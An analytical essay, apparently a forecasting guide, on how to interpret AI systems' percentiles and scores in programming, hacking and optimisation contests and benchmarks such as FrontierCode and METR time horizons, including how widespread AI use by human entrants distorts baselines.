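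Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, created FrontierCode to measure how well AI handles such requests. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 experienced developers built the tasks from open-source projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They also defined what would make a change good enough to merge (accept into the project). A model might have to follow the project's conventions, reuse existing code and write tests that would catch real bugs.

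Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version, released in October, that puts more emphasis on thoroughness. For example, a request may mention a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in another part. A thorough programmer would fix both without being told.

The best model at launch was Claude Opus 5.5, with 45.5%. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of a newer model, and Fable 5.2 raised the best score to 49.1%. These scores are modest compared with the contest results of 2026, when AI systems won programming finals and got full marks at the mathematical olympiad.

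Models that look similar in contests also score differently on FrontierCode. Kimi K3 reached a gold-medal score on the 2026 mathematical olympiad problems in Cline's test, and a perfect score in another test. On FrontierCode 2.0 it scored 17.7%, well under half of Opus 5.5's score.

Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that, in the previous version, each attempt earns points on a weighted list of criteria but gets zero if it fails an essential one. The published score averages these points over five attempts, so a score of 49.1% doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of a model's changes.

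We also can't say what human percentile the 49.1% score on FrontierCode represents until skilled programmers attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. FrontierCode's standard may be higher than many good programmers meet in their daily work. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the code that the real project merged, and the company's reviewers often found subtle problems in the merged version, so some of the human code that maintainers accepted might lose points on the benchmark.

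### Is the gap closing?

The best argument that the gap will last is that much recent progress came from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds clear acceleration in several measures of AI progress, but notes that this acceleration may not extend to tasks where correctness is harder to check.

Tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, support this. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The first result would be more informative if we knew how many human researchers' designs the same staff would have found useful, since many of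 those probably fail too. Still, designing a good test is a normal part of a researcher's job, and zero useful designs is a poor result for models that can beat nearly everyone in a programming contest.

Other evidence suggests that the gap is closing. The same METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks and are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

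AI can also do some research programming that is much closer to real work than a contest is. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Its creators took the software behind 48 published computer-science papers and deleted the code for each paper's main contribution. An AI agent then had five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that worked better than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48.

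The order of the models on this test differs from their order on FrontierCode:

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCS 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 58% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 46% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 54% |

Gemini 4 Argon was far behind GPT-6 Astra at writing mergeable code but slightly ahead at improving researchers' code. Argon's lead was only four tasks and could be luck, but Astra's 16-point lead on the first test clearly didn't carry over to the second. FrontierCS 2 is also more like a heuristic contest than FrontierCode is, because an agent can measure whether its program is improving. FrontierCS 2 results are therefore weaker evidence of progress on vague requests.

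Progress on FrontierCode is hard to judge because Cognition has changed the test. In June, Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reported that the best model scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks and predicted that the benchmark would be useful for years. By October, Opus 5.5 had scored 54.6% on version 1.1, though probably on a broader set of tasks, and Cognition had already released version 2.0. Scores on version 2.0 rose from 45.5% to 49.1% in two weeks, but they came from two different models released close together, so they don't establish a trend.

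Results from actual work may be more informative than a contest ranking. Anthropic reports that its November models helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, designed three working electronic devices and solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. These examples are impressive, but we can't tell from a list of successes how often the models failed.

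METR has also studied whether AI is speeding up research inside Anthropic. It concluded that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) METR thinks most of the acceleration probably comes from AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

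If METR is right, AI is already very useful for work that no contest measures. It can be this useful without having the same mix of skills as a human researcher, because Anthropic's staff can choose the research questions, clarify vague requests and reject bad code, while models do the parts they are good at. A large speed-up is therefore compatible with the weaknesses that FrontierCode and METR's tests found, though it would be much harder to explain if models had to do the whole job alone.

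## What is a human percentile worth once the entrants use AI?

By 2026, many entrants in open contests were using AI themselves. This can lower an AI's percentile a great deal even if neither the AI nor the unaided humans have changed.

Suppose 1,000 people enter a contest without AI, and an AI system beats 950 of them. A year later the same people enter again, but 400 of them, drawn evenly from the strong and the weak, now use a newer AI that beats the old one. The old system still beats 95% of the 600 people who work alone, which is 570 people. But its percentile in the whole field has fallen from the 95th to the 57th. If a share a of the entrants use an AI that puts them ahead of the system:

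new percentile = old percentile × (1 − a)

The number of entrants above the system has also risen, from 50 to 430. So this count, which stayed steady when many beginners joined a contest, isn't a reliable measure here either.

We could correct the percentile by dividing it by 1 − a, where a is the share of entrants who used AI, but organisers rarely know that share. A system at the 57th percentile of the whole field would be at the 95th percentile among unaided people if 40% of the field used AI, but at the 71st if only 20% did.

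Removing the AI users from the standings doesn't always help either, because they may be stronger or weaker than the other entrants even without AI. Suppose the 400 include all 50 people who could beat the old system without AI. The remaining 600 are all weaker than the system, so it would be at the 100th percentile among them, five points too high.

### Open hacking contests in 2026

The change has been most obvious in capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking contests. *The CTF scene is dead*, a post published on a personal blog on 1 May 2026, argues that open scoreboards no longer measure human skill cleanly. Its author won Australia's largest CTF several times, then joined the international team TheHackersCrew and placed well within the top ten of prestigious contests until the end of 2025.

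By this account, GPT-4 could already solve many medium puzzles from a single prompt, but it didn't ruin the contests because it mostly failed on hard ones. Claude Opus 4.5 made a much bigger difference, because a team could write a program that started a copy of Claude on every puzzle, let it run for an hour, and then work only on the puzzles still unsolved. The essay calls open contests "pay-to-win" because a team that can afford more computing can solve all the puzzles faster.

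It also reports that many strong players have lost interest, and that PlaidCTF, where Claude solved nothing in 2025, no longer runs. An AI's percentile falls when teams it would once have beaten use AI to overtake it, and rises when expert teams above it quit. It is therefore hard to tell whether a 2026 percentile is too low or too high.

The essay is one disillusioned player's view, but it fits what happened when the organisers of RITSEC's 2026 contest, a small university event, tried to ban AI. They disqualified a little over 100 of about 800 teams for using it, including 28 of the 36 entrants in the world's top 50 on CTFtime, the main ranking site for CTF teams. They examined only the teams near the top of the scoreboard, so the number of rule-breakers lower down is unknown. Some of their evidence was a matter of judgement, such as whether a team's explanation of its solution sounded like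 an AI's. Still, if the best teams use AI even where it is banned, they probably use it at least as much where it is allowed.

KalmarCTF relied on trust instead. Teams could declare that they had used little AI and appear on a separate scoreboard, which had no prizes and so gave them little reason to lie. This is a sensible way to get a nearly human ranking from an open contest. But if the strongest teams prefer to use AI, that ranking will exclude them, and an AI compared with the remaining teams will rank too high.

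Others want to change the contests. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Debono offers $100,000 from the security company OtterSec, mainly for new formats. Debono blames the usual format, in which a team either solves a puzzle or doesn't. Once AI can solve nearly everything, the differences between teams come mostly from luck and spending. In June 2026 Debono tried a different kind of puzzle, in which teams studied the software of a shooting game and built bots to play against each other. There is always a stronger opponent to beat, so the scores have no fixed ceiling.

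This may make contests more enjoyable, but it would not restore the human baseline, because Debono expects teams to use AI and thinks that is fine. A forecaster would get more from two of the stopgaps Debono lists: on-site events that ban AI and live contests where players share their screens.

### Hack The Box's AI and human teams

At its 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, Hack The Box tried to separate teams by whether they used AI, by looking for accounts designated for an AI agent. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 54 teams had such an account. They included 17 of the top 25 teams (68%) but only 16 of the next 75 (21%).

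This method will have missed many AI users, such as players who pasted puzzles into a chatbot or ran an agent from an ordinary account. The share of top teams using AI was probably higher than 68%, then. The figures also don't show that agents caused the high placings, as Hack The Box's researchers acknowledge in *Top security teams use AI agents, says Hack The Box* (Woollacott, 2026). Strong teams may adopt new tools sooner.

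A contest called NeuroGrid, which Hack The Box ran in November 2025, allows a more direct comparison. AI-augmented teams and human-only teams worked on the same 36 puzzles:

| Comparison | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Solve rate, all active teams | AI-augmented teams 3.2 times as high |
| Solve rate, top 5% | AI-augmented teams 1.69 times as high |
| Speed | AI-augmented teams three to four times as fast |
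| Best human-only team | 36 of 36 puzzles |
| Best AI-augmented team | 32 of 36 puzzles |

The first figure probably exaggerates how much AI helps people who are trying, because many human teams barely take part, while an agent keeps going for as long as its owner runs it. Nearly everyone in the top 5% must have made an effort, so 1.69 is the better estimate. But the teams that chose to use AI may have differed in other ways. If some of the human-only teams quietly used AI, the true advantage was larger.

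The human win reflects the performance of only two teams, and the losing team used models that are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about what the best AI-assisted team could do today.

An AI-assisted person's rank depends partly on how well that person uses AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* describes an on-site contest in which 41 of the 95 participants agreed to use an assistant that recorded their conversations. Many planned to work alongside it, but they increasingly handed it whole puzzles as the contest went on. Some people who knew little about hacking but had a lot of practice with AI achieved competitive scores, while people with a moderate knowledge of hacking who were new to AI solved few puzzles.

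An autonomous agent would have placed second in that contest, but so many people in it had AI help that this rank doesn't show how the agent compares with unaided people. The rank does suggest that most of the participants would have done better to let the agent work alone.

### Codeforces and the supervised contests

On 14 September 2024, Codeforces banned AI tools during rated rounds, but contestants work at home and the site can't check what they do. Pan and colleagues contrast this with the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where organisers search contestants before they enter and have them use computers with no internet access.

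*When the Scaffold Stays On*, a study by Song Yao of Washington University in St. Louis, uses both kinds of contest to examine how practising with AI affects skill. It follows 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025, of whom 2,480 also appear on ICPC or IOI finals rosters. The other 7,939 are active users who had reached a rating of at least 1400, so the study leaves out most beginners.

Yao looked for signs of AI use in people's practice submissions because it couldn't be observed directly. Someone who submits AI-written programs should solve more problems on the first attempt and need fewer attempts per solved problem. They should also make fewer quick retries after a failure, partly because code you didn't write is hard to fix. Yao combined these three measures into a single score for AI-style practice.

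The score is only a rough proxy. The share of problems solved at the first attempt rose by about six percentage points more among users who joined after the coding assistant GitHub Copilot launched in June 2021 than among those who had joined by 2018. But users who joined between 2019 and the launch did about as well as the post-launch group at the same stage of their careers, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

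Among users who had not reached the ICPC or IOI finals, those with a score one standard deviation higher gained about 18 fewer rating points on average, compared with an average gain of about 300. Among finalists, the difference was about 4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. ICPC finalists who joined Codeforces after Copilot's launch and shifted more towards AI-style practice tended to have higher team scores at the finals, where they had no AI.

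Yao's explanation is that some people use AI to learn more and others use it to avoid learning, and only the first kind get through the supervised qualifying rounds. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The ICPC result is based on 67 people. Finalists were also more likely than other users to stop practising regularly, and after allowing for this, the difference between finalists and other users could be close to zero.

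The study was not designed to measure cheating in rated rounds, but it suggests that hidden AI use had probably not badly distorted the ratings of established users by the end of 2025. If many people had raised their ratings by using AI during contests, we might expect those who practised in an AI-like way to have gained more than others. Instead, they gained 18 points less, a small gap that turns an even chance of finishing ahead into about 53%.

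This inference has two weaknesses. Some people may practise honestly and cheat only when the rating is at stake. The models of 2026 are also much stronger than those available for most of the study, so a Codeforces percentile from late 2026 should be trusted less than one from 2023.

### An unattended agent wins ISUCON

ISUCON, a Japanese contest, avoids the problem of hidden AI use by allowing any use of AI. Teams have eight hours to make a slow web service as fast as they can. *ISUCON2026 問題解説と講評* (whywaita, 2026) reports that 856 teams registered in 2026 and 662 completed at least one scored test.

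whywaita, who helped write the problem, explains that the organisers discussed banning AI. They decided that a complete ban was impossible in practice and that the fastest entry should win by whatever means. But they worried that the contest would come down to who spent the most on coding agents. People preparing for the event had found that agents could quickly beat the winning scores from earlier years.

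So the organisers wrote a problem that an agent could not solve just by reading the code. The service was a photo-sharing site with servers in three regions of the world, and every message between regions took an extra 100 milliseconds. Some difficulties were visible only in the logs or on the running servers. The organisers also left out a common database mistake that had appeared in nearly every earlier contest, partly because agents now fix it instantly.

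An agent still won, according to laiso (2026) in *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい*. The winner, kawasy, a former chief technology officer of Wantedly, let a system built on Claude Code run for all eight hours without stepping in. kawasy had spent more than three months on the harness, testing combinations of tools on past problems and writing new problems for practice. laiso argues that this preparation mattered more than the unattended run.

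The runner-up intervened a little more. In *ISUCON2026 準優勝 参加記*, ichyo (2026) describes mostly watching Claude Code work, with OpenAI's Codex joining in the afternoon. ichyo occasionally asked questions, such as why a server was idle, and these sometimes led to the next improvement. pirosiki (2026), in *ISUCON2026に参加して学生2位でした*, describes a team of two who planned not to read or write any code themselves. They came 36th, in the top 5.4% of teams that completed a test, with 211,213 points. ichyo scored 475,546, more than twice as many.

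All three teams left the coding to AI, so access to AI can't explain why one came 1st and another 36th. Their preparation, models, spending and a few human decisions could all have contributed. Luck played a part too. ichyo's program scored from about 410,000 to 500,000 points with the same code, and only the last run counted. ichyo stopped after a run that scored 475,546 and took second place. The previous run scored 452,697, which would have placed fourth.

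The first place that kawasy won measures a model together with three months of an expert's engineering. If a beginner had started kawasy's system on the morning of the contest, it would presumably have done just as well, so the rank doesn't measure how well kawasy could tune a website that day. The result would probably have been much worse if kawasy had entered Claude Code without the harness, or the harness with a model from 2024.

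The result still shows that a model available in late 2026, in the right harness, can do eight hours of difficult technical work without help and beat hundreds of teams. It doesn't show that a one-line request to the same model would do as well. Nor does it give a human percentile, because many of the other teams were using agents too.

### Human baselines that still work

Supervised contests such as the IOI and the ICPC finals still rank people working without AI. To ensure this, organisers have to forbid AI and cut off access to it, because contestants can still use it when they meet in person. At the 2026 Codegate finals, where an autonomous AI came 18th, some of the human teams also used AI.

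These contests are limited because their entrants are few, young and highly selected, and the best AI systems have surpassed them. Nvidia's system outscored every student at the 2026 IOI, so a percentile there can no longer measure further progress by the leading systems, though it can still be useful for assessing smaller and cheaper models.

Supervised results could also help make online rankings more reliable. Pan and colleagues propose catching cheats by checking contestants' online results against their offline ones. A developer could use the same check to rank an AI only against online contestants whose supervised results are about as good as their ratings suggest. That group would be small and stronger than the whole field, but its members would be much less likely to have got their scores by using AI.

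Another option is to rank the model against standings from before AI was good enough to help entrants. The cutoff depends on the contest. Codeforces rounds held before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 should be nearly free of AI help. For hard hacking puzzles, the cutoff may be as late as 2025, if *The CTF scene is dead* is right about when models began to solve them. But many of the old problems and their solutions are very probably in a new model's training data.

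Researchers can avoid most of these problems by recruiting people, watching them work and giving them new tasks. They can also choose tasks that no contest covers, such as fixing a bug from a vague report. But skilled people's time is expensive, so samples are usually small and seldom include the very best. A paid tester may also try less hard than a contestant who wants a title.

Even testers who work without AI may not provide a fixed standard. *When the Scaffold Stays On* cites a study of doctors who search for precancerous growths in the bowel. After the doctors began using AI, they found a growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4%. If programmers lose practice in the same way, testers recruited in 2027 will be easier to beat than similar people would have been in 2021, and an AI that hasn't changed will rise in percentile.

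## How should a forecaster turn a percentile into a capability estimate?

A forecaster can turn a contest percentile into a rough capability estimate in six steps:

1. Restate the claim in full, with the pool, the date, and the conditions for the AI and the humans.
2. Recalculate the percentile among active entrants.
3. Estimate how many people could beat the AI, including people who did not enter.
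4. Convert the result to a rating, or to another scale whose steps mean roughly the same thing at the top as in the middle.
5. Widen the range to allow for luck and for results that the developer may have left out.
6. Discount for transfer if the question is about anything other than contests.

### First among 804 people

The Japanese company Sakana AI's contest agent, ALE-Agent, won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 in December 2025. Sakana AI announced that the agent had beaten 804 human participants.

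The result shows only that one system got the best score on one production-planning problem in four hours on 14 December 2025. The system called GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro a total of 4,773 times, at a cost of about $1,300. Contestants had to decide when to upgrade machines that make apples and machines that make those machines. Sakana doesn't report how many of the 804 human contestants used AI themselves.

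Counting only active entrants changes nothing here, because a winner is also first among them. But with nobody above the agent, the estimate k/q is zero, so we need an upper bound instead. If N people could have beaten the agent and each had a chance q of entering, the chance that none of them entered is (1 − q)^N, or roughly e^(−qN). This falls to 5% when qN is about 3, which gives:

upper bound on the number of people who could beat the AI ≈ 3 ÷ q

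| Assumption about people who could beat the agent | q | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of them entered | 50% | 6 |
| One in five entered | 20% | 15 |
| They entered as often as other active AtCoder users | 13% | 22 |
| Most of them rarely use AtCoder | 2% | 150 |

The 13% comes from Imajuku and colleagues, who counted just over 6,000 users active in these contests within two years. The best players probably take part at a higher rate. A forecaster can check this against AtCoder's published standings and ratings. If 40 of the 100 highest-rated users entered, q would be 40% and the bound would be seven or eight people.

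The bound covers only people who would have beaten the agent on that problem on that day. The agent's rating over all its contests was 2592, which ranked 66th among active users, so 65 people were rated higher. If each of them independently had a 20% chance of entering and, having entered, an even chance of beating the agent, the chance that none of them beat it would be about 0.1%.

That calculation treats the 65 people as independent, but they would all have faced the same problem. If the agent found an unusually good approach, they would all have lost for the same reason. Yoichi Iwata, who oversees the contests at AtCoder, said that the agent had tended to choose approaches the problem's author expected and to succeed by implementing them well. This time it found a better solution than the author intended. The win therefore shows how good the agent was in one of its best performances.

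A single win doesn't correspond to any finite rating, so the 2592 from the agent's whole record is the better figure. It includes results from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which probably biases it downward as an estimate for the December version. But AtCoder's formula biases it upward by rewarding good days without penalising bad ones, and Imajuku and colleagues recommend using an AI's average performance instead.

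Companies are more likely to publicise a win than a 30th place. This selective reporting is less of a concern than usual here, because the agent competes under a public account, fishylene, whose history anyone can read. But this win was ALE-Agent's first, so the result is compatible with an agent that usually loses. An agent with an 8% chance of winning each contest would have a 63% chance of at least one win in twelve attempts.

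A reasonable estimate is that between 5 and 70 active AtCoder users were better than the agent at four-hour optimisation problems in December 2025. The upper end comes from the agent's rating and the lower end from its win.

How far the contest result transfers to planning production in a real factory depends mostly on whether the factory has a good simulator. The agent won by writing and scoring huge numbers of programs, and a company that can score schedules automatically could use it in much the same way. If managers disagree about what makes a schedule good, or the data are wrong, the result is much weaker evidence that the agent would do well there.

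### Predicting the 2026 world finals

Suppose a forecaster in January 2026 had to predict the result of the heuristic division at that July's AtCoder World Tour Finals. The right probability would depend on whether the question was about ALE-Agent specifically or any AI.

ALE-Agent would have been unlikely to win the final, and 10% would have been a generous estimate of its chances. The final brings together a dozen of the best players, including any who missed the December contest. If as many as 22 people could have beaten the agent, they could have filled every place in the final. AtCoder's *Heuristic Finalists* gives one of the 2026 finalists, eijirou, a rating of 3281, almost 700 points above the agent's. The final also lasted two days, whereas short contests had favoured AI.

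A win by any AI was much more likely, and about 75% would have been a sensible forecast. OpenAI's system had come second in 2025, when the winner's score was about 9.5% higher, according to GovTech's *Can humans prevail against AI in coding competitions?* (2025). OpenAI had a year to improve, and ALE-Agent's win showed that a second developer could beat strong human fields using models that anyone could buy. The main reasons for doubt were the longer format and the organisers' freedom to choose a problem that suited people.

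Understanding AI reported that the organisers chose a problem designed to help the humans, but OpenAI's system still won easily. Such a wide margin suggests that 75% was too low, though one result can't prove it.

ALE-Agent's win gave a forecaster almost no reason to expect OpenAI's other victory, in the algorithm division. Problems in that division have exact answers, so a contestant can't get ahead by gradually improving a rough solution.

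### Measuring ability in hours

A time horizon measures an AI against the time people need for a task, so it doesn't depend on how many people entered a contest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete software, machine-learning and security tasks as quickly as they can. It usually takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. An AI then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

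chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the human time for a task, h is the AI's time horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and b is 1, the AI has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task.

A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds on about half of two-hour tasks, but its success rate can vary widely from task to task. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A forecaster who knows which kind of task is involved can therefore predict success more accurately than by using the average rate.

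Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026 that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. METR needed the new tasks because its previous set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, the same ceiling problem that contests have.

Palisade made a similar estimate using a hacking contest, Cyber Apocalypse. Hack The Box recorded how long the median participant took from first opening a puzzle's files to submitting the flag. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* concludes that AI agents could solve puzzles that took the median participant about an hour.

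The participants' times are less reliable than METR's. The clock kept running while people slept, ate or worked on other puzzles, which makes tasks look longer than they were. But a team that never solved a puzzle has no recorded time for it, which makes hard tasks look shorter. If only the 20 best teams solve a puzzle, the median time is based on those 20 alone, and a typical team might have needed ten times as long. Nobody knows which error is larger.

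The horizon also depends on who counts as an expert. If a puzzle takes the best teams 20 minutes and ordinary teams an hour, an AI that solves it half the time has a 20-minute horizon measured against the best teams and a one-hour horizon measured against ordinary ones. Palisade recalculated its estimate using different shares of the top teams and found that the result stayed within the same order of magnitude, which still allows a threefold difference.

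Such errors matter less for forecasting dates than for describing what an AI can do today. If the human times are wrong by the same factor on every task, the trend keeps its slope and only moves earlier or later. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, a threefold error moves it by less than six months.

A reanalysis of METR's data supports this. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that if the human times were off by as much as people typically differ, the horizons would be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR happened to use more skilled people for its harder tasks, the error would vary by task and the trend itself could be wrong. METR has not published the data needed to check this.

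Human effort matters as much for time horizons as it does on Kaggle. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes a different measure, the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon was doubling every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's own measure over the same period. But METR says its testers had little incentive to finish long tasks. When *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* assumes that motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 falls to 35.9 minutes. The measure depends so much on the testers' motivation that it is a poor guide to what the AI can do.

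METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, and it expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tries to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work using figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own internal work. At 80% reliability, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the difference could come from the extrapolation, since METR did not measure those horizons directly. Still, a forecaster predicting performance on messy work should consider dividing a benchmark horizon by ten or more.

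### Scales with even steps

Item-response models, which exam designers use to compare people who took different tests, can measure ability without any human times. Each task has a difficulty d and each AI has an ability a:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(d − a))

An AI whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. An advantage of one unit raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of which AIs solved which tasks. This is close to how Codeforces rates its problems, and it works even if two AIs attempted different sets of tasks, as long as the sets overlap enough.

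*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) applied this approach to 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that equal multiples of human time are not equally hard for AI. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose steadily with longer ones. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who treats every doubling as an equal step will overrate progress between two and 30 minutes.

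The same formula applies to benchmark percentages. An AI that goes from 2% to 4% on tasks of equal difficulty gains 0.71 units of ability, and one that goes from 10% to 20% gains 0.81. One that goes from 10% to 12% gains only 0.20. Fast progress can therefore look small in scores near the bottom of a benchmark, just as it can in percentiles near the top of a contest.

Even these steps are equal only in how they change the odds of success. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no scale on which one more unit always means the same improvement, as one more degree does for temperature. This is a good objection to claims that AI is "improving exponentially" in general. It matters less to a forecaster who only wants to know when an AI will pass a particular test, because the scale then only has to predict that result.

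For questions about how rare an ability is, we can use a scale based on the whole population:

level = −log10(share of people who could do as well)

An ability that one person in ten has is at level 1, and one that only one person in a million has is at level 6. A recruited sample of ordinary adults can measure the lowest levels, but measuring the higher ones takes contests and an estimate of who didn't enter. The scale makes large uncertainties easier to handle. If between 6 and 150 of the world's eight billion people could have beaten ALE-Agent in December 2025, its level was between 7.7 and 9.1.

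The drawback is that a skill can be rare because it is difficult or because few people have tried to learn it. Hardly anyone can read Sumerian, for example, though many people could learn to. A high level on this scale shows that an AI can do something few people can do now, but it may be weak evidence of how hard the task was for the AI.

### What to ask about the human baseline

All these conversions need good information about the people in the comparison. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* that existing human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to support many claims of "super-human" performance. They provide a checklist for reporting human baselines.

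McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, offer another, which they developed with 23 experts for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. A developer that uses a human baseline should:

- describe the people and how it recruited them
- give statistics for their performance
- explain how their test differed from the AI's
- explain how it got them to perform well

Under the standard, a developer without a human baseline should explain why one would not be suitable or feasible, and offer another comparison. Developers should also report the exact model version, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. McCaslin and colleagues say the standard would be fairly easy to extend to other fields.

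OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 was in the top 10% on the bar exam is inadequate because OpenAI never said which test takers it meant. Sakana AI's announcement is better because it names both models, counts the calls to each, gives the cost and links to the full standings. However, it gives little information about how much effort the 804 people made, and no measure of uncertainty. A live contest happens only once, but Sakana could have run the agent several more times on the same problem afterwards, as Nvidia did after the 2026 informatics olympiad.

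The STREAM standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet every requirement with a bad test, such as one with a sample of ten unmotivated students.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions about AI. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

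| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers' median, December 2024: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd: best score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of contest problems | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
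| Most forecasters: METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |

The first forecast was the median of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences, and it was wrong by about 28 years. Todd gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027. He says this was partly because he expected a bigger gap between answering difficult questions with known answers and having new ideas. In mathematics, then, the mistake was to underestimate how well the first ability would transfer to the second.

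Todd also blames uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster progress since 2024 would last. He often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued.

Forecasts of wider effects were more accurate. Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't had one. A forecaster correcting for past underestimates should therefore raise forecasts of test scores and contest ranks more than forecasts about the economy.

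A change in the test can make a forecast hard to score. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a central range of 15 to 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*), because METR had just estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original prediction, but it comes from a harder set of tasks. On the old tasks, the same models might have scored well above 40 hours.

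Bold public predictions have a different record. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of its 12 forecasts by August 2026, and only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four that failed included predictions that AI would make radiologists obsolete and that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025.

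This doesn't contradict Todd, because the site collects the loudest predictions and people who exaggerate tend to be loud. Its pool is as self-selected as any open contest's. Five forecasts are also too few to show that predictions about medals are more accurate than others, but the medal prediction was much easier to settle because the olympiad publishes a cutoff.

Counting hits and misses also loses information, since a prediction that comes true a month late counts the same as one that never does. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) instead graded their scenario, *AI 2027*, by the speed of progress. They estimated that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the forecast pace, and revised that estimate to about 75% in July. At 75%, a change predicted to take 12 months takes 16. An estimate of pace is more useful to the next forecaster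 than a list of misses because it suggests how much to adjust.

### Writing a question about a rank

A single mark can decide the answer to a forecasting question about a medal. Google DeepMind's system missed gold by one point at the 2024 mathematical olympiad and reached it in 2025, but its rank rose by less than one percentile point. A forecaster who had predicted "no gold in 2024" would have been right as much by luck as by judgement. It is better to forecast a range for the AI's score and another for the number of people ahead of it. If a yes-or-no question is necessary, asking about several thresholds is more informative than asking about one.

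The question should also specify which AI counts. "Will ALE-Agent win?" and "Will any AI win?" should have received very different probabilities in January 2026. The second depended on which AIs could enter, and AtCoder announced only one AI entrant, from OpenAI. Questions about any AI should therefore specify how they resolve if the organisers admit none or the contest is cancelled. For an open contest, the question should also specify whether people who use AI count as human entrants.

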